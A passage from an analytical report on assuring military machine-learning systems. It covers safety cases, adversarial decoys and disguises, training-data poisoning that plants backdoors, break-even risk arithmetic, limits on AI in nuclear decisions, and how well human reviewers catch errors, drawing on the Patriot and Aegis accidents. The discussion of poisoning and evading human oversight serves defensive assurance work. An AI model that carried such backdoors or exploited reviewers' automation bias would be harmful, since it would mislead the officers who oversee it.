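MIL-STD-882E also deals with accidents, and its severity scale covers injuries, environmental damage and financial loss. The exposure of an intelligence source has no obvious place on that scale. According to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, the standard contains no guidance on AI or ML. In *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), two Pentagon officials reported that a review had found 62 gaps in the standard. A working group was considering whether to revise it or replace it with a civilian one. No successor seems to have appeared,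 and in June 2026 GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still listed an amendment from September 2023 as the current version.

### Evidence against an enemy

A safety argument can rely on a failure being rare. Suppose the classifier fails only when snow is on the ground, the sun is low and smoke obscures part of the picture. If weather records show that this happens on one day in 200, the risk of an accident may be small. But an enemy who learns of the weakness can cause the failure deliberately by lighting a smoky fire on a snowy evening.

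JSP 936 requires teams to analyse risks in both peaceful and hostile surroundings. Their security analysis must cover misleading inputs, leaks and poisoned training data as well as ordinary computer security. An enemy may deliberately push the system outside its intended conditions, so teams must also consider whether it should then stop safely or keep working.

The team must also state in the argument which adversary it assumed. In the ranking case, the second claim could become "An enemy who can download the parent model but lacks our version, and who can try one disguise a night, cannot keep the number of launchers in the top 500 below 15." The red team then has a specific claim to disprove, and the planner knows to reopen the case when an assumption about the enemy no longer holds, for example after the enemy captures a drone carrying the model.

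Assumptions about the enemy are often harder to monitor than assumptions about safety. An altimeter shows when a drone is too high for the classifier to work, but nothing on the drone shows that somebody has copied the model from a contractor's computer. For each assumption about the enemy, the case should name the person who would find out if it became false, and explain how they would find out. If nobody would, it is safer to argue the case as though the enemy already had the model.

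Security evidence also goes out of date sooner than ordinary accuracy figures, because attackers get better tools even if the system and its surroundings stay the same.

### Records of data, models and suppliers

Some evidence concerns where a model came from. The Ministry of Defence requires its teams to assure and document the origin of all training and test data, including third-party data, partly to make sure that an adversary has not planted vulnerabilities in it. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the official responsible for the risk must have enough information about its assumptions and known weaknesses.

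A supplier who builds on other companies' software must also give compelling reasons why this has not undermined confidence in the result. That will be difficult with commercial foundation models if Khlaaf and colleagues are right that the models' developers cannot trace everything that went into them. The ministry accepts that its own teams may have to fill such gaps.

Even complete records prove less about a model's behaviour than they may seem to.

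| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on the model file | The file has not changed since someone with the right key signed it | Whether the model was already sabotaged |
| Inventory of data, parent models and software | What the supplier says went into the system | Whether the list is complete and the listed items are sound |
| Log of who collected and labelled the data | Who had an opportunity to tamper with it | Whether anyone did |
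| Retraining by the customer from the recorded data | The customer's model owes nothing to the supplier's training process | Whether the data contain planted examples |

Suppose a supplier's training text includes the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment. The inventory can list the text's source correctly, and the supplier can sign the finished model, without the inventory or the signature revealing the backdoor those documents create.

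The records are still useful. A valid signature supports the claim that nobody swapped the model between the supplier and the drone. If a published parent model has a backdoor, an inventory lets the army find every system built on it. Retraining would remove a backdoor that a dishonest contractor had hidden in his choice of random numbers, though it may be too expensive for a large model. None of this supports a claim that the model has no hidden behaviour.

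### The Nimrod safety case

A written safety case can also fail to protect anyone. On 2 September 2006, the RAF patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

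Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish," according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety". He criticised safety cases for being too long, obscurely worded and routinely outsourced to industry, and for lacking input from the people who operated the equipment. Some audits had checked only the process. In another speech, Judiciary UK's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said budget cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry. He saw the underlying cause as a failure of leadership, culture and priorities, which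 a better diagram of claims and evidence would not have corrected.

A model's long record without a known failure is similar to the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. The model's record may be even weaker evidence, because a missed launcher, unlike a crash, leaves no wreckage to investigate.

Britain kept using safety cases, and one bad case does not prove the method useless. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to the military aviation regulator set up after the Review (UK MAA, 2014). It rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", which might have encouraged their writers to look for danger instead of trying to prove safety.

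According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Review also proposed that such cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". AMLAS, with 34 pieces of evidence for one component, could easily produce a case with too many documents. For each document, the planner can ask which claim would fail if the document were wrong. If none would, the case probably doesn't need the document.

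### Making the case harder to fake

The unit that will use the system knows the work best and should help write the assurance case, but someone who gains nothing from approval should then try to refute it. Appointing an independent challenger is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and was still seriously flawed. The challenger needs access to the model, the data and the failed tests, and the right to attach objections that the project team cannot edit. If the challenge leads to no changes in the claim, the conditions or the tests, the planner should check how thorough it was.

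The writers should also state their doubts beside the claims they affect. In the ranking case, one doubt might be that the red team never tried smoke. A more serious one is that ranking would hide a perfectly disguised launcher better than random selection did. Analysts had a one-in-20 chance of seeing the launcher under random selection, but they would never see it if its disguise always sent it to the bottom of the ranking.

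The unit could respond by spending 50 of its 500 daily views on images picked at random from outside the top 450. Each image in that group would have about a one-in-190 chance of being picked. That is too low to rely on for finding a particular launcher, but if a disguise was hiding 40 launchers a day, analysts would see one about every five days and know that something was wrong with the ranking. The unit might not have thought of this check if the writers had left the doubt out.

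Finally, the planner should fix the evidence thresholds before testing starts. JSP 936 asks teams to define performance targets and to say how they will demonstrate each requirement. In the ranking case, the threshold is 15 launchers. If the red team gets the number down to 14, the claim fails. An official might still have good reasons to use the system, but would have to admit to lowering the standard. Without a threshold set in advance, the army might decide that 14 was enough, particularly if it had already bought the drones.

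A threshold must also specify how many trials are required, or a few lucky results could satisfy it. Choosing the number takes judgement, since mathematics alone can't show that 15 is acceptable and 14 is not. A project team that wants to pass may choose a number it knows it can reach, so the challenger should have to agree to it before the first test.

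## Weighing the remaining risk against the cost of not using the system

An assurance case can establish what a system does well and which attacks it has resisted. But an official who rejects the system still has to get the work done some other way, so the decision also depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Comparing the options

The planner can usually use the system fully, restrict its use, use the older method, or delay while developers improve the system and testers learn more about it.

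A hypothetical target recogniser searches drone video for missile launchers. In full use, its detections go straight to the artillery. In restricted use, an analyst first checks each detection against the video, and some launchers leave before the check is finished. Under the older method, analysts search the video without the software.

The planner worries most that the enemy will park decoys beside a crowded shelter and the recogniser will mark them as launchers. The table gives invented figures for the lives each option saves in a month, compared with the older method.

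| Option | No attack works | An attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 14 saved | 70 lost |
| Restricted use | 10 saved | 6 saved |
| Older method | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 0 until the delay ends | 0 until the delay ends |

When the attack succeeds under full use, the artillery kills 84 people in the shelter. The recogniser still saves 14 lives elsewhere, so the net loss is 70 lives. Under restricted use, analysts recognise the decoys, but checking them takes time, so the system saves 6 lives instead of 10.

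Restricted use does better than the older method in both columns, so the army should use this recogniser in some form even though the enemy can fool it. If an official insisted on a perfect recogniser, ten more people would die in an ordinary month.

The comparison can mislead if someone leaves out an option. Suppose the chance of a successful attack this month is 10 per cent. Full use then saves 5.6 lives on average, so its supporters can truthfully say that it beats the older method, even though restricted use saves 9.6.

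Delay also has a drawback, because the unit has to keep using the older method. Starting restricted use while testers gather the evidence needed to justify full use is usually better than waiting. Delay is better if even restricted use could do lasting harm, for example if the model would be on drones that the enemy is likely to capture.

The planner should also check that the unit could carry out each option. Restricted use needs analysts with time to check the system's output, and the unit may be unable to return to the older method if it has let its analysts go. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a plan to run language models on warships and with Marine units, where they must work even when the enemy cuts communications. A ship that was cut off could not get approval from shore, so restricted use would require a trained person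 on board.

### A break-even rule

Compared with restricted use, full use is a gamble. Let G be the gain from full use when no attack works, D the net loss when one does, and p the chance that an attack works in the period. On average, full use gains (1 − p)G and loses pD, so it is better only if

(1 − p)G > pD, which means p < G/(G + D)

In the example, G is 14 − 10 = 4 lives. D is 76, the difference between saving 6 lives and losing 70. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 76), or 5 per cent. One successful attack cancels the gains of 19 months without one, so full use is worthwhile only if an attack succeeds in fewer than one month in 20.

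The balance could be the other way round for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. If waiting for a person to approve each shot would lead to 60 more deaths, and a successful deception would lead to 20, the threshold is 60/80, or 75 per cent. Even a gun that is easy to fool could then be worth using in full.

### How many trials the rule requires

After 300 failed attempts by a red team, the chance that an enemy with 20 attempts would succeed at least once could still be as high as 18 per cent. The true chance may be much lower, but the tests have not shown that it is below the recogniser's threshold of 5 per cent. If it really were 18 per cent, about ten more people would die each month under full use than under restricted use.

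To find out how many trials would show this, let q be the highest success rate per attempt that keeps the chance over 20 attempts to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.95, so q ≈ 0.0026

By the method used for the 300-attempt bound, the red team needs about 1,170 clean trials to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence.

Since the rule compares averages, a planner could argue for using a best estimate of p instead of an upper bound. One standard method treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at first, then adjusts for the results. After 300 failed attempts with no successes, it gives a 6.2 per cent chance that at least one of the next 20 attempts will succeed. That is still too high, but about 380 failed attempts with no successes would be enough.

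The choice between 380 and 1,170 trials depends on how cautious the planner wants to be. The planner has good reason to be cautious, because the next 20 attempts will come from an enemy who may try something the red team did not.

### Where the rule breaks down

The enemy chooses when to attack, so the loss in an average month is the wrong figure to use. Suppose he saves his decoys for a major offensive, when fooling the recogniser would lead to 760 deaths instead of 76. Full use would save 44 more lives than restricted use over eleven quiet months, then lead to 760 deaths in the twelfth. A system can therefore be better in almost every month and still be the worse choice overall. If D is 760, the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent.

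The chance of an attack also depends on how the army uses the recogniser. The enemy gains little by fooling it while analysts catch its mistakes, so a planner who watched it in restricted use might put p at 2 per cent and approve full use. Once detections go straight to the artillery, the enemy has a reason to assign his best engineers to fooling the recogniser. If that triples p to 6 per cent, approving full use was a mistake.

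Using many copies of one model creates a different problem, because the same trick may fool them all. For example, ten divisions might use the recogniser in full, each with a 4 per cent chance of being fooled this month, while the army has enough spare analysts to take over in two of them. The chance that three or more divisions fail in the same month is about 0.6 per cent if the failures are independent, but if one trick fools every copy, there is a 4 per cent chance that all ten fail.

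The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so applying the rule to each division separately would miss the difference. The planner should apply the rule to the whole army and count the loss from ten simultaneous failures, which may be far more than ten times the loss from one.

Buying different models helps, but perhaps not enough, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. Lohn notes, however, that an attacker without a copy of a model will find it harder to make the model give a particular wrong label. Different models may therefore protect better against an enemy who wants decoys labeled as launchers than against one who only wants launchers missed.

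Counting everything in lives also leaves out the moral question of whose lives they are. The 14 people saved may be soldiers and the 84 killed may be civilians, and many people would deny that saving the soldiers offsets killing the civilians. Other harms, such as exposing an intelligence source, are even harder to convert into lives.

The planner can instead work out how many lives the source would have to be worth to change the decision. If full use saves four extra lives but has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the source, it is worthwhile only if officials value the source at less than about 400 lives. Nobody could defend an exact value, but officials may be confident that the source is worth far more or far less than that.

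Sometimes nobody can defend any estimate of p, because the system is new and the enemy hides what he can do. The planner can still calculate the threshold and ask whether there is a good argument that p is below it. That may be easy to show for the ship's gun, whose threshold is 75 per cent. It would be much harder with a threshold of 0.5 per cent. If the enemy made 20 attempts, showing that p was below that threshold would take about 12,000 trials without a failure.

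### Deciding without exact numbers

A planner who is unsure of the figures can use ranges. Suppose G is between 2 and 8 lives, and D is between 40 and 200. The threshold could then be anything from 1 per cent (2/202) to about 17 per cent (8/48). If everyone agrees that p is under 1 per cent, full use is better whichever figures are right. If p is above 17 per cent, restricted use is better. After 300 clean trials, p could still be on either side of the threshold, so the planner needs more evidence and can use the ranges to see which figures are worth estimating more precisely.

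Another approach compares the worst outcome of each option. In the recogniser example, full use could lose 70 lives, the older method would save none, and restricted use would still save 6. The planner can also compare regrets, meaning how far each option could fall short of the best alternative. The largest possible regret is 4 lives for restricted use and 76 for full use.

These methods need no probabilities, but they depend heavily on which events the planner includes. For example, the planner might add a day when the enemy fires so many missiles at once that analysts could not keep up. If full use would save 100 more lives than restricted use on that day, the greatest regret for restricted use rises from 4 to 100, and the comparison favours full use. One far-fetched event could reverse the decision in the same way, so each event needs a plausible account of how it could happen.

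The threshold also depends on whether the army can reverse its decision. Suppose full use begins in one sector, with observers checking every strike and analysts ready to take over. If the army can stop using the system after the first mistake, D might fall from 76 to 16, which would raise the threshold to 4/20, or 20 per cent. The existing 300 trials would be enough to meet it.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss a June 2026 presidential memorandum. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the memorandum's standard to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". He also describes the United States as a customer that cannot easily walk away from technology it did not design.

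The option to stop using a system later is worth little unless the army keeps the people and equipment it would need to work without it, and unless someone notices when the system fails. A trial period may not reveal a weakness if the enemy is holding back an attack until later, and stopping after a failure can't undo deaths or leaks of secret information.

### The argument for speed

Using the older method for six months would lead to 60 more deaths than restricted use, if no attack worked in that time. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody investigates a launcher that analysts never had time to find, whereas a mistaken strike leads to an inquiry. Officials who are blamed only for the systems they approve will tend to wait too long before approving one.

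Rivals are also fielding flawed machine-learning systems. An army that finds most enemy launchers within a minute, with some errors, may defeat one that takes an hour to be sure. If the slower army waits for software that nobody can fool, it may have to fight the whole war without a machine-learning system.

Using a system also shows an army how it performs in conditions that testers would not think to try. Real operators work in bad weather and under fire, and each trick the enemy reveals gives developers a new example for training. Frequent updates may also be a defence, because an enemy who has spent two months studying a stolen copy could find that the army has replaced it. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes learning faster, and more quickly replacing whatever doesn't work, as a plausible way for the United States to get ahead of China.

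The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, accepts this argument and considers moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment", which broadly means software that does not always behave as intended. General Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, also reported benefits in the conflict with Iran. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* quotes him as saying that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds and helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react.

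### The argument for restraint

An army can learn only from failures it notices, and it may never find out about launchers the system missed. If the enemy is saving its best attack, commanders will grow more confident over months of use even though the system is no safer.

Fast updates also make earlier tests less relevant. If developers replace the recogniser every month and each version needs 1,170 clean trials, the red team must run about 14,000 a year. Testers can save effort by concentrating on what changed, but then they have to assume that the rest of the model behaves as before.

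It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders would adapt faster. In 2020, Lohn thought attackers could generally move faster, because finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that a countermeasure would take days to weeks is more encouraging, but that period begins only when someone notices the attack.

A rival's haste in fielding a system isn't always a reason to hurry. If the rival's recognition system is easy to fool, buying decoys may be the better response. The rival's system strengthens the case for full use of one's own only if it increases the benefit of full use, for example because the rival's artillery now fires sooner and slow checks lead to more deaths.

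Rapid adoption may also spread a weakness before anyone finds it. In a discussion described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants worried that rapid expansion could multiply the technology's vulnerabilities and outpace institutions' ability to govern it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes a similar point and says military systems should consistently meet clearly defined performance standards.

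Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for judging success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. This criticism is not entirely fair, because the department also asks for measures of mission impact in its strategy. But the measures it lists do not include resistance to attack.

### What evidence would favour each side

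Much of this disagreement is about facts that an army could investigate.

| What to find out | Result that favours speed | Result that favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| How much the system improves on the older method | It saves many more lives in a fair trial | Most of the gain disappears when analysts get the same time and footage |
| How soon users notice an attack | Within hours, in exercises without warning | Only when the red team tells them |
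| How long a repair lasts | The red team needs months to beat the new version | The red team beats it before most units have installed it |
| What rivals gain from their own systems | They find and hit targets sooner | They waste ammunition on decoys |

Cooper's remarks support the claim that the tools are fast, but they do not settle the first question, because they include no error rates and no comparison with what his staff would have decided without the tools.

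Writers also disagree about whether an army has to choose between speed and safety. Nguyen calls it a false choice and wants both from the start. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that faster adoption has usually meant weaker accountability, and vice versa. Nguyen's approach is more convincing where testing can continue during restricted use, because it then delays only the move to unrestricted use.

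In the recogniser example, restricted use would save 10 of the 14 lives that full use would save in a quiet month. The argument for speed is therefore a strong reason to begin restricted use now, but a much weaker reason to go straight to full use. That second reason would be stronger if the restrictions removed most of the benefit, as they might with the ship's gun.

### Uses ruled out whatever the test score

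For a few uses, the sensible policy is to refuse in advance, however well the system does in tests. The main example is letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

The break-even rule helps explain why. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people. If that loss were a million times the gain from automating the decision, the threshold would be about one in a million. Even if an enemy tried to deceive the system only once, showing that the risk was low enough would take about three million trials without a failure. Those trials would have to resemble a real nuclear crisis, and nobody has data from a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to check whether they do.

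The decision is also irreversible, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile. A fixed rule has an advantage over case-by-case judgement because officials adopt it before a crisis, when they are not frightened or short of time. If rivals believe officials will follow the rule, they have less reason to fear that a software error will start a war, and so less reason to strike first.

The best argument against the rule is that people may be too slow. Under launch-on-warning, a country fires before incoming missiles land, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the country's leaders might have only minutes to decide. A government that expects to be killed in a first strike might also want retaliation to be automatic, in the hope of deterring the attack. In other situations, leaders would have days or weeks.

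The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes John Shanahan, a retired US general, who wrote in 2025 that making nuclear decisions much faster or reducing human involvement in them would probably do more harm than good. His judgement seems right. Automatic retaliation might deter a deliberate attack, but a false alarm, including one caused by an enemy or a third country, would also trigger it.

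Governments broadly accept the principle of human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records supporting statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. But the countries have not agreed on definitions, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce it. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

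Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in 2024. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The difference matters because a rule that only requires a human to decide doesn't protect against errors in the information that person receives. If software mistook a rocket test for an attack, a president could personally order a launch in response and still comply with the rule.

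Even so, a ban on every use of AI in nuclear warning might go too far. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* suggests that faster analysis of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time to think. It also warns that software able to track another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race if that country began to doubt its ability to retaliate. For uses like these, the remaining risk needs to be compared separately with the cost of not using the system, and a false alarm would count as an extremely large loss.

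US law is still changing. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would go further by prohibiting the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had still not settled the wider defence bill by mid-November.

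Some uses may deserve a ban even if the software makes no mistakes. Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens is an example, because a more accurate system could do more harm. Nguyen describes a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded use of the AI company Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Better test results could not have resolved the dispute, which was partly about who has authority to rule out a use. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

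Countries have found it much harder to agree on a ban for autonomous weapons in general. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that countries at talks in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" rules by 2028 but did not commit to negotiating a binding treaty. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The balance of gain and loss varies greatly between autonomous weapons. A ban on every weapon that selects and fires on a target by itself could also cover the ship's gun, and its crew would then have to wait for someone to approve each shot.

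## Limiting role and autonomy through human approval and operating bounds

Restricted use can range from letting software suggest where to look to letting it fire once an officer agrees. The table lists six steps for the hypothetical launcher system and the successful attacks that would still do harm at each.

| Step | What the system does | Successful attacks that still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Background advice | Summarises where the enemy has tended to park launchers | False reports, planted over weeks, that mislead everyone who reads the summaries |
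| Ranking | Puts drone images in order for analysts | Disguises that send a launcher to the bottom of the list; enough decoys to fill the top |
| Recommendation | Names a target and suggests a strike | Disguises; decoys that an officer accepts |
| Action with approval | Prepares a strike and fires once an officer approves | Disguises; decoys that the officer does not recognise in the time available |
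| Action under supervision | Fires unless an officer stops it | Disguises; decoys that the officer does not recognise before the shot |
| Independent action | Finds targets and fires by itself | Disguises; every decoy that fools the model |

Disguises that hide targets from the system do harm at every step from ranking onwards, because nobody can approve or stop a strike that the system never proposes. Reducing autonomy therefore protects against false targets but not missed ones. It also does not stop an enemy from stealing the model.

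Moving from ranking to recommendation changes the human's task, even though the step can seem small. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes military software that processes intelligence and gives advice from software that nominates targets. An analyst working through a ranking has to find the launcher in the picture himself, while an officer who receives a recommendation needs a reason to reject it and may have only what the system shows him.

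Approval and supervision also make different demands on people. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls control "in-the-loop" when people make all or most of the decisions, and "on-the-loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, concluded that people are very poor at on-the-loop control.

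### How much a reviewer helps

How well human approval protects against a weak model's errors depends on the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and stops. Armed forces often respond to worries about a weak model by promising that a person will approve each action. National policies such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons are also meant to ensure human oversight of force.

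After 300 failed red-team attempts, the chance that an enemy with 20 attempts would succeed at least once could still be 18 per cent. Suppose success means getting the model to mark a decoy as a launcher, and an officer must approve each strike. If the officer catches 90 per cent of these errors, the chance of a mistaken strike falls to about 2 per cent (0.18 × 0.1), but if he catches 30 per cent, it is about 13 per cent (0.18 × 0.7). He would have to catch 72 per cent to bring it down to 5 per cent.

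The rate at which human reviewers catch the model's errors has to be measured on errors that an enemy causes. An officer may reject nearly every lorry that the model mistakes for a launcher but accept a plywood launcher that the enemy built to fool both people and the model, so his approval adds almost no protection against such decoys.

Testers can measure how often an officer catches decoys by slipping the red team's best ones into his normal work. If he catches 27 out of 30, they can be 95 per cent confident only that his true rate is above about 76 per cent. An enemy with an 18 per cent chance of fooling the model could still have about a 4 per cent chance of causing a mistaken strike. Testers also need to count the real launchers he refuses, because he could catch every decoy by refusing every target.

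### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

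Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

These figures do not measure how often participants caught errors, because changing an answer was sometimes right. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, little better than chance. People who are guessing have no strong reason to keep their first answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about trained analysts than its size might suggest.

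*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to people closer to the job, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

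The cadets probably caught fewer than 92 per cent of the AI's errors, because these figures appear to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so had nothing to switch. Those errors would get through in an actual review too. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, cadets would have caught nearer 69 per cent of the errors and civilians 34 per cent. An attack that fools the model 18 per cent of the time would then still succeed about 6 per cent of the time with cadets reviewing and 12 per cent with civilians. This is a rough estimate, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

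The experiment may also have made review easier than it is in the field. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while an officer approving strikes usually sees the system's mark first. The experiment did not test whether people notice what a system has missed. The cadets may well have done better because of their training, but they also knew more about AI and were better at the task, and the study could not establish the cause.

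The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested system more is normally sensible, but an attack can make the system wrong without changing how it is described. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite a review which found that people wrongly rely on software more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore catch fewer errors after months in which the system has worked well.

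### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track and classify aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors to hit them. Both can wait for a person to order each shot, or fire by themselves while a person watches. Their best-known accidents involved no enemy deception, and Patriot's mistakes came from criteria that engineers had programmed, not from machine learning. But the crews, like someone reviewing a machine-learning system, had to notice when the software was wrong.

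*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) found that the US Army and Navy used very similar technology in different ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft could fail.

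On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the plane an electronic request to identify itself, received no reply and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

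The battery crew's check was not independent, because the software had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy missile. Asking again therefore gave the crew little new evidence. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without its crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method and had no direct data link to headquarters that might have shown it where friendly aircraft were.

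After that accident, commanders added a human decision before Patriot could fire. Hawley describes how they kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could choose a target but not shoot. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, and did not realise that he was approving a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode, and one fired at once. With no enemy missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

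The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had done its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with no damage from any of them. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats. The board thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended more control by operators.

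Relying more on people doesn't remove the danger, because they can override a system that is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. It also covers the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

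The British inquiry blamed the Tornado accident on both overly broad criteria in the software and the crew's training. Better training would not have narrowed those criteria. The accidents show that a crew can fail to stop a mistake even when it has the power to, but they are too few, and their conditions too different, to show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer.

### What changes the catch rate

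Independent information probably matters most. An officer could spot a crude decoy in the original video but not from a symbol on a map, and a thermal image might expose a more convincing decoy, because plywood does not warm up like an engine. If he has only the video, he may catch the model's errors, but he still can't see anything the camera missed.

The officer who approves strikes also needs time to use the information. If the system proposes 40 strikes an hour, one officer has 90 seconds for each, including the time to open the video. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe how a US Army corps used the Maven targeting software with 20 people to match a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check as many targets as 2,000 did, each would have a hundred times as many to check.

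Too little work can be as harmful as too much. After the Patriot accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to demand sustained vigilance. It would be better to keep shifts short and mix in decoys so that operators regularly have something to find.

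Frequent false alarms lead people to stop checking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept halting with unclear error messages. Operators pressed a key to clear them dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine did malfunction, one operator kept restarting it and gave a patient repeated overdoses. An enemy could create the same habit by using cheap decoys to trigger approval requests from the launcher system all night.

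Training helps if it includes the mistakes that reviewers will have to catch. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly aircraft had atrophied. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but Hawley reports that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. For an ML system, reviewers should train on the red team's latest disguises and decoys as soon as testers have finished with them.

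The reviewer must be free to refuse. An officer who has to explain every launcher that escapes, but never a strike on a decoy, will learn to approve. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standing procedures can have the same effect if they require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If an officer has approved 500 proposals in a row, the planner should plant a few decoys among the next ones to find out whether the model is excellent or the officer has stopped looking.

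### Bounds on independent action

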